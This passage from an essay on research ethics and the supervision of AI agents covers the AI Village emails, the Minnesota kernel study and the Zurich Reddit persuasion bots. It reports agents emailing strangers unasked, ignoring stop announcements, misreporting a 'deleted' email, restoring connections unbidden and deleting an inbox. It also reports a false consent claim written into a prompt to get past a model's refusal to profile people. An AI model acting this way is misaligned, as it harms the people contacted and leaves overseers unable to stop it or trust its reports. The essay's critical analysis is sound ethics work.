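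A supervisor can set a standing rule that no prototype gets a channel to the outside world until they have agreed to it. A supervisor who didn't set one should answer for that, even if they only heard on Monday about an experiment that students started on Saturday. If a student ignored the rule, the student deserves most of the blame, though the supervisor still owes an explanation to anyone the agent bothered.

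### The AI Village emails

The staff of AI Village, which is run by the nonprofit Sage rather than a university, faced the same problem. Since April 2025, the project has given AI agents computers, a group chat and open-ended goals. On December 25, 2025, the goal was to do random acts of kindness, and an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 sent an unrequested thank-you email to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. Pike responded publicly, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry."

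*How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs the events from the project's public logs. The agent emailed three well-known programmers in 29 minutes. It sent the message to Pike about six minutes after reporting that it had found his address. An operator who read the logs every evening would have learned of the email hours after it went out.

The staff had already had a warning in November, when the project reported that its agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and game journalists in two weeks. Most contained factual errors or inventions, and many presumably never arrived, because the agents had made up most of the addresses. Willison thought the staff had concentrated on the errors and so missed the main problem, which was that agents were emailing strangers without human review.

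After the Christmas emails, the staff told the agents not to send unsolicited email, both in their prompt and in a message. Adam Binksmith, the project's co-creator and, according to Gizmodo, Sage's director, conceded that the staff probably should have done this when the agents first started emailing organizations. He thought the emails had wasted very little of anyone's time, but admitted that people had reacted more negatively than the staff would have predicted. A supervisor who wasn't involved in the project's daily running might have predicted the reaction better.

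Binksmith defended giving the agents email accounts, saying the project wants to see how well they do real tasks such as running a shop or organizing an event. Willison first thought the staff should have cut off the accounts instead of changing the prompt. But an agent with open access to the web could register for a free account elsewhere, so some instruction was still necessary. An agent may ignore an instruction or find a way around a block, so a university group would want to use both and also restrict which websites the agent can reach.

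The email to Pike stated that it came from an AI system and gave the project's web address, but it was signed only with the model's name. Willison saw several comments from people angry with Anthropic, which had no part in running the experiment.

### The email to Henry Shevlin

In late February 2026, Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge, received an email about one of his recent papers from a sender that described itself as an autonomous agent running on Claude Sonnet. The person behind the agent took most of a month to come forward. Fast Company's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you* identifies that person as Alexander Yue, a physics and computer science student at Stanford University. Yue had written the agent in 306 lines of code, given it memory, web access and a limited credit balance, and told it to work out for itself what it wanted to do. The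 agent also wrote to a researcher at Anthropic and another at Google DeepMind.

Fast Company calls the system "Stanford-built" under its headline, but the article doesn't mention a laboratory, course, supervisor or university approval. It establishes only that a Stanford student built the agent as an experiment. That isn't enough to conclude that the university was involved or that anyone there besides Yue should be held responsible for the emails.

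For Shevlin, it would have made little difference at first. The email gave no usable way to reach a person, and when Shevlin replied, the agent couldn't read the reply, perhaps because of an error. If the project had been part of a thesis, it should have had a supervisor, but Shevlin could have written to them only if the email had named them.

Shevlin seems to have found the email more interesting than annoying, but other recipients may not. Tom's Guide's *This isn't a Turing test scenario* relays a New York Times report that an agent wrote to Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, to ask for money to keep it running. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a volunteer who helps maintain widely used software describes how an agent published an attack on the volunteer's character after the volunteer rejected its code. Nobody knew at the time who owned the agent, and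 the operator came forward only later.

### Dividing the duties for one agent with an email account

Suppose a doctoral student runs an agent that organizes a department's seminar series. It has its own email account, through which it invites speakers from other universities and answers questions about the program. The student is the operator, a postdoc in the same group is the deputy, and a professor supervises them both. A reasonable division of duties would be:

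| Duty | Who does it | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve a new outward channel, such as email to outsiders or a forum account | Supervisor | Before the agent gets access |
| Approve the first email to each outsider | Operator, or deputy if the operator is away | Before the email leaves |
| Read all sent mail and all changes to the agent's instructions | Operator | Every working day |
| Read ten sent emails and the week's changes to the instructions | Supervisor, who picks the emails | Every week |
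| Stop the agent | Operator or deputy, without asking anyone | At any hour, with one of them on call |
| Answer complaints | Supervisor, with facts from the operator | Within two working days |

Much of this follows familiar advice. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2023 OpenAI report whose recommendations include human approval for high-stakes decisions, logs of an agent's actions, identifiers that trace the agent to a person, and a way to shut it down mid-task. The table adds who in a university group would handle each one.

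Approving first emails should take little time. The AI Village agents' 300 emails in two weeks come to about 21 a day, which one person could read in about twenty minutes at a minute each, and the seminar agent would probably send far fewer. The group should enforce the rule in the mail system by holding any message to an address that isn't on an approved list, because the agent may edit or ignore an instruction in its own files. Once a speaker has replied, the agent can continue that conversation without approval.

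Some studies need an agent that acts freely, and approving every first contact would spoil them. The group can instead recruit people who agree to hear from the agent, or the supervisor can approve a type of recipient in advance. For example, the agent could email forty volunteers without asking, while the mail system blocks its emails to anyone else. The case for asking first holds whether or not an unrequested email makes its recipient a participant in the study, because the email takes up their time.

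The operator should read the mailbox and the machine's records rather than rely on the agent's summaries, given what happened with Ash's "deleted" email. Reading the ten emails and the changes to the instructions would take the supervisor perhaps fifteen minutes. That is a quarter of the weekly hour of supervision that many doctoral students don't get, so a supervisor with several such agents would have to hand some of the reading to a postdoc. The supervisor should choose the emails, since an operator might choose flattering ones.

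Nights are easiest to supervise if the agent does little then. OpenClaw lets operators restrict heartbeats to certain hours, and the mail system could hold outgoing messages until morning. Someone still needs to be able to stop the agent, and should test this from wherever they will be overnight. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that when an OpenClaw agent began deleting the inbox of Meta's director of AI safety, she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

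The operator and deputy should stop the agent by shutting down its machine and suspending its email account, not by sending it a message. One Northeastern agent announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but kept responding. Another accepted orders from someone who wasn't its owner. Suspending the account matters because an agent could reconnect itself to email after the operator disconnects it. According to Bau Lab, the agents once helpfully restored a crashed email connection at 3 a.m. without being asked.

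Neither of them should need permission to stop it. A Northeastern owner once panicked and took down the agent Flux, believing it was stuck in an endless exchange with another agent. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages. A false alarm like that with a seminar agent would delay a few replies.

Every email the agent sends should carry the supervisor's name and an address that people read. Complaints should be answered by a person who can do what they promise, not by the agent. When a researcher whom the agent Ash had named objected, Ash replied that the record was gone, although the names were still in its current session. It also agreed to leave the chat server, although only an administrator could remove it.

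As with new channels, the operator should get the supervisor's approval before giving the agent any new power, such as administrator rights or access to money. A new goal also needs approval, even if it seems harmless. When AI Village's staff asked its agents for kindness, the agents emailed strangers. The same rule applies to a new model, which may behave differently under the same instructions, and to a change of operator. If the student leaves and nobody has taken over, the agent should be off.

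## When contact with the public becomes research on people

An agent that invites seminar speakers writes to strangers every week, but that alone doesn't make the strangers participants in a study. If its operator later writes a paper on how academics respond to invitations from software, they may well become participants. The Common Rule, the US federal rule on research with human subjects, defines what counts as such research. Work outside that definition needs no ethics review under the rule, though a university can still ask for one.

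### The US test

The definition in the Department of Health and Human Services' *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020) covers a project only if it is research and involves a human subject.

Research means a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Testing and evaluation can count, so a group may be doing research even if it thinks of its work as engineering. A student who runs two versions of a department's chatbot to find out which style of answer people trust is doing research in this sense, while a student who fixes the chatbot so that it gives better answers is not. The definition excludes some activities, such as journalism and biography that focus on particular people, but few AI prototypes fit these exceptions.

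A human subject is a living individual, so a company or software program cannot be one. Other people's AI agents on Moltbook were therefore not human subjects of the Northeastern study, but their owners could have been if the team had gathered information about the owners.

A living person can become a human subject through contact or through private data. The contact route applies when an investigator obtains information through an interaction or intervention with the person and uses, studies or analyzes it. Interaction includes communication, and intervention includes changing someone's surroundings for research purposes, which could include putting a bot in a forum. The private-data route applies when an investigator obtains or uses identifiable private information, even without contacting the person. Information is private if the person could reasonably expect that nobody was recording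 it, or gave it for a specific purpose and could reasonably expect that it would not be made public. It is identifiable if the investigator can readily work out whose it is.

An anonymous visitor who chats with a prototype for five minutes can be a human subject, because under the contact route the information doesn't have to be private or identifiable. Researchers sometimes argue that they need no review because they collected no personal data, but that rules out only the private-data route.

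At UW-La Crosse, a chatbot's conversations with people would probably count as interaction, even though the definition describes interaction as contact "between investigator and subject" and a group might argue that a chatbot is not an investigator. The ethics committee there recognizes in its guidance that an AI tool can collect data through interaction or act as an extension of the researcher. This seems right, since the group chose to have the system talk to people and decided what to do with the results.

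A human subject must also be someone "about whom" the investigator obtains information. A researcher who phones a library to ask how many books it holds learns something from a living person, but not about that person. If the researcher phones to find out how politely librarians treat callers, the librarian is a human subject. Many disputes about AI prototypes are over whether the information obtained is about the people the prototype interacts with.

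### Wider standards

Other standards cover some work that the Common Rule's definition of research leaves out. Marshall University compares that definition with the one used by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices. The FDA's definition covers certain experiments that involve "a test article and one or more human subjects", where the test article is the product being tested. It doesn't require the experiment to aim at general knowledge. A group whose chatbot fell under FDA rules could not avoid them by saying it was studying only the chatbot.

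The Menlo Report (2012) adapts the Belmont principles to research on information and communication technology and asks researchers to consider people beyond the study's direct subjects. IEEE S&P (2021), a statement from the organizers of a leading computer security conference, quotes the report on "secondary stakeholders", whom a study can harm and who may also have a right to decide for themselves. The Menlo Report is guidance rather than law, so it doesn't give US ethics committees any additional jurisdiction. But a group that follows it has to consider bystanders even when nobody meets the legal definition of a human subject.

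### Public demonstrations, ratings and emails

A web demonstration that keeps no logs is the easiest case. Visitors communicate with the group's system, but the investigators obtain no information about them, so the visitors are not human subjects. The group should check that it keeps nothing, because web servers often store more than their operators realize. The demonstration could still insult a visitor or give dangerous advice, but the legal test does not cover these harms.

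Many groups keep logs to find faults and only later think of studying them. Suppose a group has ten thousand conversations from its demonstration and decides to publish a paper on what people ask chatbots. It obtained information about people through an interaction and is now analyzing it to learn something general, so the visitors seem to meet the test even if none of them gave a name. The group could reply that it had no study in mind when the visitors typed. That reply is weak if the demonstration was part of a research project from the start. It is stronger if the group built the site purely for publicity and found the logs years later, and a committee might then treat the work as a study of existing records. In either case, the time to ask the committee is before the analysis, because the group can't take the conversations back after publishing them.

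A different group that downloads the published conversations has had no contact with the visitors, so only the private-data route applies to it. If that group can't readily tell who anyone is, its work probably falls outside the rule. The same conversation can be research on people in one laboratory but not in another. Most of the duty of care falls on the group that collected the logs, which can still remove names and the most sensitive exchanges. Those steps may not be enough, since UW-La Crosse warns that an AI tool may make it possible to re-identify people by combining many data points. Federal agencies must re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years.

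In another common design, visitors see answers from two systems side by side and choose the better one. If the group only wants to know which system is better, a committee could accept that it is mainly studying the systems, not the visitors. But each vote also records what a particular person prefers, and the project becomes more like research on people once the group asks whether older visitors vote differently or whether flattery wins votes. Because a question about age is so easy to add, the group should describe to the committee the analyses it might run as well as the one it has planned.

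When an agent emails a stranger, whether that person becomes a human subject depends on what the researchers study. If they study only whether the agent followed its instructions, they are learning about the agent. If they count who replied or analyze the replies, they are using information about the recipients that they obtained by communicating with them. If a university group had run AI Village's Christmas experiment and reported only the number of emails sent, Rob Pike would probably not have been a human subject, even though the email would have angered him just as much.

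Replies often arrive before anyone has decided whether to study them. If an agent's operator gets an interesting reply and wants to include it in the paper, the group should first ask both the ethics committee and the person who sent it.

### The Minnesota kernel study

In August 2020, Kangjie Lu, a faculty member at the University of Minnesota, and Qiushi Wu, a graduate student there, tested a method of attack on Linux kernel developers who had not agreed to take part. The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system. Anyone can propose a change to it, called a patch, by emailing the developers. Senior developers called maintainers review the patches and decide which to accept. Wu and Lu wanted to know whether an attacker could hide a security flaw in a small patch that seemed to fix a minor bug. They called such patches "hypocrite commits".

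In *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*, Wu and Lu (2020) describe how they used a software tool to find three places in the kernel that were one condition short of a vulnerability, each of which they could link to a real minor bug. For each bug, they wrote a patch of fewer than five lines that supplied the missing condition, along with a correct patch to send afterwards. They emailed the flawed patches. When a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, they pointed out the flaw, asked the maintainer not to apply the patch and offered the correct one. By their account, this worked in all three cases.

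The maintainers did not know who was writing to them. Machek (2021), on the kernel mailing list, quotes a timeline by the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board that lists five emails sent "under false identities" between August 4 and August 21. IEEE S&P also counts five patches: three flawed ones, a valid one that entered the kernel, and an unrelated one that the group accidentally sent from one of the false accounts. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) counts four, probably because it leaves out the unrelated patch. None of the flawed patches entered the kernel.

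Wu and Lu had not applied for ethics review, because they "honestly did not think this is human research". The conference accepted their paper, and several people objected when Lu posted its abstract on Twitter in November 2020. Four security specialists, including Linderud and Torres-Arias, then wrote to the conference's chairs. In their letter, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, they complained that the researchers had experimented on people with no sign of approval, and said that members of the kernel's core team had never heard of the study.

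The chairs told the authors, Wu and Lu, to take the question to their university's ethics committee. The committee decided that the study was not research on human subjects and so was outside its authority. Wu and Lu cited the decision on December 15, almost four months after the last email. They called it a "formal IRB exempt letter", but an exempt study is still research on people, and the committee had found that this one was not. The conference kept the paper.

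On April 6, 2021, the group sent the kernel developers five patches from a new project. The university says the group sent them in good faith, but concedes that they were unnecessary and of poor quality. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, assumed they were another test and banned the whole university from contributing. In the University of Minnesota's *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021), dated April 21, the department's leaders wrote that they had learned the details that day and had suspended the research.

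Kernel developers began to revert and re-examine 190 earlier patches from the university. According to a comment under *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), an article on the Linux news site LWN, 85 developers helped with the review. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the kernel's development, sent the university a list of demands. One was that future ethics reviews of experiments on people should normally ensure that those people consent, as Tom's Hardware reported in *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University*.

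The researchers apologized on April 24 in the University of Minnesota's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021). They had not sought permission, they explained, because the maintainers would then have been "on the lookout for the hypocrite patches". Two days later, Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper so that they would not benefit from an improper study and others would not copy it. They now thought they should have asked the community's leaders to approve the aims and methods beforehand. In a May message to Lu on the kernel mailing list, Cook (2021) accepted a further apology. Machek asked whether the kernel developers owed one too, since on April 29 Kroah-Hartman was still describing the university's patches as sent in bad faith.

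The conference's program committee had meanwhile reviewed the whole case, including the ethics application. It concluded that the group had given the ethics committee too little detail about the experiment. Program committee members could not agree on whether the study was research on human subjects, but they had no doubt that it had violated the autonomy of secondary stakeholders. They thought an experiment on a simulated software project would have taught at least as much with far less potential for harm. They also found the paper's description of the patches ambiguous and in places misleading. The maintainers had rejected the three flawed patches for various reasons, not necessarily related to the hidden bugs, so the experiment offered little support for the paper's main claim.

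The organizers admitted that they too had made mistakes, including failing to follow up an ethical concern that one reviewer had briefly raised. They also regretted letting the authors seek an ethics decision after the experiment was over. For 2022 they planned a standing ethics committee with the power to reject a paper whatever its technical merit, even if a university had approved the research. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, count the affair among the controversies that have increased interest in research ethics at security conferences.

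The university committee's decision is hard to defend under the wording of the Common Rule. The researchers emailed living people and used their reactions to support a general claim about how easily a flawed patch could pass review. Those reactions were information about what the people did. The open letter even explains that publishing the flawed patches would identify the people who had responded. The committee's best excuse is that it didn't have all the facts.

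The group needed an outside opinion before sending the first email. Closer supervision would not have helped, because the faculty member was a coauthor and knew what the group was doing.

### AI-written papers sent to human reviewers

A team that tested its AI system on conference reviewers in 2025 asked permission first. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, had worked with researchers at the University of British Columbia and the University of Oxford on the AI Scientist, a system that devises machine learning experiments, runs them and writes up the results. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that they submitted three papers written by the system to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) to find out whether they could pass the same blind review as human work.

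The team had permission from the conference's leaders and the workshop's organizers, and approval from the University of British Columbia's ethics committee. The workshop told its reviewers that some of the 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones. After talking to the organizers, the team limited its submissions to three papers to avoid overloading the reviewers, according to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025). The team decided in advance to withdraw all three after review, whatever the result. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average score needed for acceptance, and the organizers thought it would very likely have got in.

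This study has a much stronger claim than Minnesota's to be about a system rather than people, because Lu and colleagues wanted to know how good the papers were and had no particular interest in catching the reviewers out. They still obtained approval from an ethics committee. The committee was Canadian, so its approval doesn't settle how a US committee would apply the Common Rule.

The arrangement wasn't perfect, because organizers can agree to the use of their workshop but can't really consent on behalf of each reviewer. The notice reduced this problem, since reviewers who disliked the idea knew enough to object. The notice also weakens the Minnesota group's reason for secrecy, because people can know that a test is under way without knowing which item is the test. Knowing this may have made some reviewers more suspicious, but with three papers in 43 the distortion was probably small. The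 distortion could have been larger for the kernel, because a warning might have made maintainers more careful for weeks, but the researchers could have waited or asked only the kernel's leaders.

Researchers have even done this with deliberate errors. Slides from NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, describe an experiment between 2022 and 2024 in which researchers wrote one paper and three variants, each with a major error in a key claim. They submitted the papers to a leading conference's review process and collected 79 reviews. This is close to what Wu and Lu did, except that these researchers worked with the conference's program chairs and had ethics approval beforehand.

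Sakana AI mentions another group that submitted papers to a different workshop track at ICLR 2025. People had written the related work sections of those papers and edited the language and citations, and the track accepted the papers although the reviewers' average recommendation was to reject them. Sakana AI was a competitor with an interest in being first, and it compares only the papers' quality and how much people contributed. It doesn't say whether the other group had permission or ethics approval, so the comparison isn't evidence of misconduct.

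### "We study the system, not the people"

Wu and Lu defended their study by saying it concerned "the patching process instead of individual behaviors". An AI group can easily argue, in a similar way, that ethics rules protect the people a study gathers information about, while its own study gathers information about a chatbot and the people who talk to it merely provide its input. On this argument, those people are not human subjects, and an ethics committee has nothing to review.

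The words "about whom" give the argument legal support. A group that uses visitors' messages only to measure how quickly its server responds has probably learned nothing about the visitors. A rule that ignored the difference between studying a system and studying its users would require committee review of every such test.

But a study of a system that interacts with people often does gather information about them, because the system's success depends on what they do. To test a tutoring system, a group has to measure whether pupils learn, and to test a persuasive chatbot, it has to measure whether people change their minds. Wu and Lu's "patching process" consisted mostly of people reading email. A group can check its study by writing the main result in a plain sentence. "The agent sent 300 emails" is about an agent, but "The review process missed the flaw" is about the reviewers, even though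 the subject of the sentence is a process.

The argument also doesn't show that nobody needs protection. Wu and Lu admitted that their study had wasted maintainers' time, which would have been true however the law defined a human subject. The Linux kernel community's *Researcher Guidelines* list other harms from deliberately flawed patches, including lost morale, damaged trust in the researcher's whole organization and risks to people who use the software. The researchers never emailed those users, who would not have been human subjects even if a flawed patch had reached their computers.

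Even research on code alone can affect the people who wrote it. *Motivation, Design, and Ubiquity* (2007), an essay on research ethics in computing, gives studies of open source software as a less obvious example of research involving people. If a study names a program and finds its code poor, readers can look up the programmers. Withholding the program's name protects them, but the essay reports the objection that other researchers then can't be sure they are evaluating the same software.

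A commenter at LWN argued that critics of the Minnesota study went too far, because by their reasoning an ordinary patch would become an experiment on humans if its sender later mentioned it in a paper. The commenter also said that comparing this kind of time-wasting to medical experiments trivialized the real abuses. A five-line patch is indeed nothing like the abuses that led to ethics committees, but small harms still call for light review, which is available. *A Context-Sensitive, Outlier-Based Static Analysis to Find Kernel Race Conditions* (2024) describes a study in which researchers sent kernel developers fixes for 32 problems and reported whether the developers accepted them. The researchers asked their faculty's ethics committee, which gave them a waiver because they would not deceive anyone. They also followed the kernel community's guidelines, under which developers have already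 consented to receive patches sent in good faith.

### Who should decide

The ethics committee or its staff should decide whether a project is research on people before the first contact. Wu and Lu came to the same view in their 2020 account, writing "Do not trust ourselves on determining human research". René Mayrhofer, one of the four who complained to the conference, argued at LWN that an academic group can't judge the ethics of its own experiments on people or choose the safeguards alone.

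Researchers may misclassify their own work even when they are honest. They have an interest in the answer, since a review can delay them by weeks, but they have also spent months thinking of their project as a study of software. Wu and Lu seem to have been sincere, but that made no difference to the maintainers. A form that asks researchers to classify their own work will often just record how they already see it. NeurIPS, for example, uses a checklist that includes a question about ethics approval for research with human subjects. *The FIL Hypothesis* (2026) justifies its answer with "No human crowdsourcing was done." That may be adequate for this paper, but research with human subjects includes more than crowdsourcing, and the Minnesota group could truthfully have given the same answer.

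A committee can also make the wrong decision, as Minnesota's probably did. It may know little about software, and it depends on what the group tells it. The request should include the exact messages that people will receive, who will receive them, what the group will record and what could happen if the system goes wrong. A supervisor can check a one-page request in ten minutes. For a series of similar demonstrations, the committee could decide once and list the changes that would require a new request, such as starting to keep logs.

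The university has interests too. Another LWN commenter, who wrote that a federal grant had paid for the Minnesota study, suspected that the university had too much at stake to call it research on human subjects. That was speculation, but the possible conflict of interest is a good reason to also consult someone from the affected community, such as a forum's moderators or a conference's chairs. They know what their members will tolerate, and unlike the committee, they can refuse access to their forum or conference even if the study is not legally research on people.

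If the committee decides that a project is outside its authority, it has not found the project to be safe or considerate. The supervisor still has to decide whether the system should contact anyone, and should put the reasons in writing, because no committee will review the decision.

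## What people must be told, and when deception can be justified

Once a project counts as research on people, researchers normally need informed consent. Before the study begins, they explain what will happen, what the risks are and that taking part is voluntary, and each person then agrees or declines. In a chatbot study, they would usually tell people that they will be talking to software and how the transcripts will be used.

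An ethics committee can relax the requirement for informed consent. It can grant a waiver, which lets researchers proceed without asking for consent, or an alteration, which lets them leave out or change part of the explanation they give when they ask. Deception means telling participants something false about a study or deliberately withholding something important, often its purpose. Debriefing means telling them afterwards what the researchers hid and why.

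People can consent to a study that deceives them about its purpose. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* cites two Irish misinformation researchers, Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, who describe studies in which participants sign up for research on news consumption in general and learn only at the end that it was about fake news. A covert experiment requires a committee to waive consent altogether, because the participants don't know they are in a study.

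### The US conditions for a waiver

Under section 46.116(f) of the Common Rule, as HHS publishes it, a committee must find and document that a study meets all five of these conditions before it waives or alters consent:

1. The research involves no more than minimal risk to the participants.
2. The researchers could not practicably carry out the research without the waiver or alteration.
3. If the research uses identifiable private information, the researchers could not practicably do it with the identities removed.
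4. The waiver or alteration will not adversely affect the participants' rights and welfare.
5. Whenever appropriate, the participants will receive additional relevant information afterwards.

Whether a waiver is justified depends largely on the meaning of "practicably", which the regulation does not define. Researchers have a scientific reason not to tell people about a study if telling them would change the behavior being studied. They do not have a good claim to a waiver merely because many people would refuse if told. Brandeis University's *Deception in Research* generally rules out deception if a fully informed person would not have agreed to take part.

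UNC's *Research Involving Deception or Withholding of Information* requires applications to explain why alternatives aren't feasible and to include the debriefing script. Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* encourages researchers to consider telling participants beforehand that the description of the study is incomplete. This works well for many chatbot studies, because people can agree to have details withheld without knowing what they are.

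When researchers deceive people about the nature or purpose of a study, the exemption for harmless behavioral studies applies only if those people agreed in advance to be unaware or misled.

### The Zurich experiment

The forum r/changemyview, on the discussion site Reddit, has 3.8 million members. People post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster can award the reply's author a "delta". Volunteer moderators enforce the forum's rules, one of which bans bots and undisclosed AI-written comments.

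Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used AI models to argue with the forum's users, who did not know they were arguing with AI. The Decoder reports a total of 1,783 comments. The comments earned 137 deltas, or about one for every 13, according to *University of Zurich halts AI study after Reddit experiment sparks legal action*, from the news aggregator Particle News.

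*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes how the system worked. For each post, it generated sixteen candidate replies. A language model compared them in a kind of tournament, and the winner appeared on the forum after a random delay. The experiment had three versions. In the generic version, commercial and open models wrote the replies. The personalized version also gave these models the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from their earlier posts. For the third, the researchers fine-tuned a model on past comments that had won deltas. According to The Decoder, the personalized replies did best, with a success rate of 18%.

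The researchers instructed the profiling model to infer these traits and falsely told it that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes this instruction. The researchers probably included the false claim because they expected a commercial chatbot to refuse to profile people without their consent.

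Many of the bots also invented personal histories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes one that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter and another that wrote "as a Black man" against the Black Lives Matter movement. A third replied to a post about sexual violence against men by claiming to be a survivor of statutory rape, and added that it was not especially traumatized. Jaidka and Ahmed studied 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators released with Reddit's permission, and found that 43% claimed a social or professional identity or a personal experience in the first person. The released comments aren't labeled with the version of the experiment they came from, so it isn't possible to tell whether the personalized replies contained false claims more often than the others.

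The researchers said they had read every comment before it was posted to make sure it wasn't harmful, a human check that AI Village's emails lacked. The check did not protect people here, because whoever did it approved the invented rape survivor's comment.

### What the ethics committee knew and advised

The Ethics Committee of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences had reviewed the plan in April 2024. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that the study was one of four in a project on whether AI could reduce polarization in political debate, and Swissinfo reports that it was the only one to use bots. The committee considered the study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended that the researchers justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules.

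The university says that such recommendations are not legally binding and that the researchers are responsible for carrying out the project. The researchers later told the forum that the university's review board had approved the study, and gave an approval number. Whether or not the number meant approval, they admitted breaking the forum's rule on AI, contrary to the third recommendation. A US committee could have made compliance a condition of approval.

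The study also changed after the review. According to the moderators' announcement, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), the committee had authorized "values based arguments", and the researchers switched to personalized and fine-tuned ones without consulting it. If that is right, the committee never assessed the profiling, which is among the hardest parts to defend. The researchers had also mentioned a provision that lets a group apply before it has worked out the details of each study. The moderators thought this invited abuse. The provision may suit a project whose studies are all interviews, but here one application covered a bot experiment on the public before its method was settled.

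### The outcome

The researchers wrote to the moderators on March 17, 2025, after the experiment had ended. The moderators complained to the university and asked for an apology, stronger oversight and no publication. The ethics committee's chair replied that the committee had investigated carefully and issued a formal warning to the principal investigator, but had no legal authority to stop publication. The chair also argued that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the project's insights were important and its risks minimal.

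On April 26, the moderators told the forum's members about the experiment. Two days later Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. Reddit banned the remaining accounts. By April 29 the university had said that the researchers had decided not to publish, and that its committee would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand. The researchers at first defended the study, but later issued what they called a "full and deeply felt apology".

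Neither the university nor Reddit appears to have published a further finding since then. Dominika Blonski, the data protection commissioner for the canton of Zurich, told Swissinfo that she was concerned about the apparent profiling but had not opened a formal investigation. Her office's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025*, has no heading on the case, which makes a major investigation in 2025 unlikely but doesn't rule out a smaller one.

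### Who was responsible

The university has given two accounts that are hard to reconcile. A spokesperson confirmed to Retraction Watch that the university had formally warned the principal investigator. But the university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards. On this account, no Zurich researchers or students were engaged in the study while it ran, so the researchers are responsible for it, not the university.

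The university has withheld all the names and the department, citing privacy, so outsiders can't tell whether the principal investigator was the lead researcher who had left or a colleague who stayed. If it was the lead researcher, the university warned someone it no longer employed, and the warning can't have had much force. If it was a colleague, somebody at Zurich was answerable for the experiment, even if they took no part in running it. Even Jaidka and Ahmed call the researchers "unknown, external" in their abstract but place them at the University of Zurich in their introduction.

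The researchers deserve most of the blame on either account, since they wrote the instructions and posted the comments. But the university's claim to have had nothing to do with the study is weak. When the moderators complained, its committee investigated, imposed a penalty and gave an opinion in favor of publication, which suggests that the university regarded the study as its own. The university had also let an approval remain in force after the person who applied for it stopped working there. Brown University makes students close their studies before they graduate, and a similar rule for departing staff would have forced someone to take over the project or end it in September 2024.

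Because of the confusion, Blonski could not start before establishing whether to investigate the university or individuals. A forum member who wanted to complain could email the researchers at an anonymous address or use the contact form for the university's ombudsperson.

### The researchers' defense

The researchers argued that the question is very important to society, that telling people would have made the study unfeasible, and that the risk was low. They concluded that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, even though they had to break the forum's rules. They also pointed out that people visit this forum to hear arguments against their own views.

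The question matters because propagandists will use AI if it can change minds at low cost, and forums need to know how well it works. The moderators replied that researchers had already studied the subject extensively, which is partly right. Jaidka and Ahmed cite a randomized trial in which people who debated a personalized language model changed their attitudes more than people who debated humans. But they say such studies don't show how models behave in an open forum where people argue back, so a field experiment could have added to that research.

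It is less clear whether this experiment added much. Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) reports that the researchers found their AI three to six times more successful than humans at changing views. But a delta is a user's public statement that their view changed, and it doesn't show what they believed a month later. The moderators also thought that using several models for different parts of the work made the results harder to interpret. Dominique Sprumont, who chairs the research ethics commission of the Swiss canton of Vaud, called the scientific quality "more than dubious" and told Swissinfo that "Bad science is bad ethics." An important question justifies imposing on people only if the study can help answer it.

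The strongest part of the defense is the claim that disclosure would have ruined the study. People who know they are arguing with a bot may argue differently, so a study that labeled each comment would have measured the persuasiveness of labeled bots. But the moderators noted that OpenAI had found another way to study persuasion. It tested its models on a downloaded copy of posts from the same forum, without experimenting on anyone who didn't know. With this method, the original poster never sees the reply, so somebody else has to judge whether it would have changed the poster's mind.

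Other groups have asked for people's consent before having them argue with AI. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), participants agreed to take part, were warned about contentious content and could stop at any time. The researchers told them only afterwards that they had been talking to a language model. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) followed a similar plan. At the end, everyone learned whether their persuader had been a person or an AI and received the correct answers to the factual questions. Both studies used the concealment that the Zurich researchers said they needed, but their participants had chosen to be in a study.

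Researchers may not need to conceal the AI to study persuasion. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports experiments whose participants knew they were talking to an AI and that what they read might be inaccurate. The models still persuaded them. Everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy then went through a debriefing that corrected it.

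These studies don't reproduce a forum, because volunteers in an experiment have been asked to pay attention and know they are being watched. A Zurich researcher could fairly argue that only a live forum shows how people behave when they don't expect an experiment. But the team could still have asked the moderators to post a notice that some comments in the coming months would come from AI, without saying which. The organizers of the 2025 machine learning workshop gave their reviewers this kind of notice. The team's real difficulty was that the moderators would have refused, as they later confirmed.

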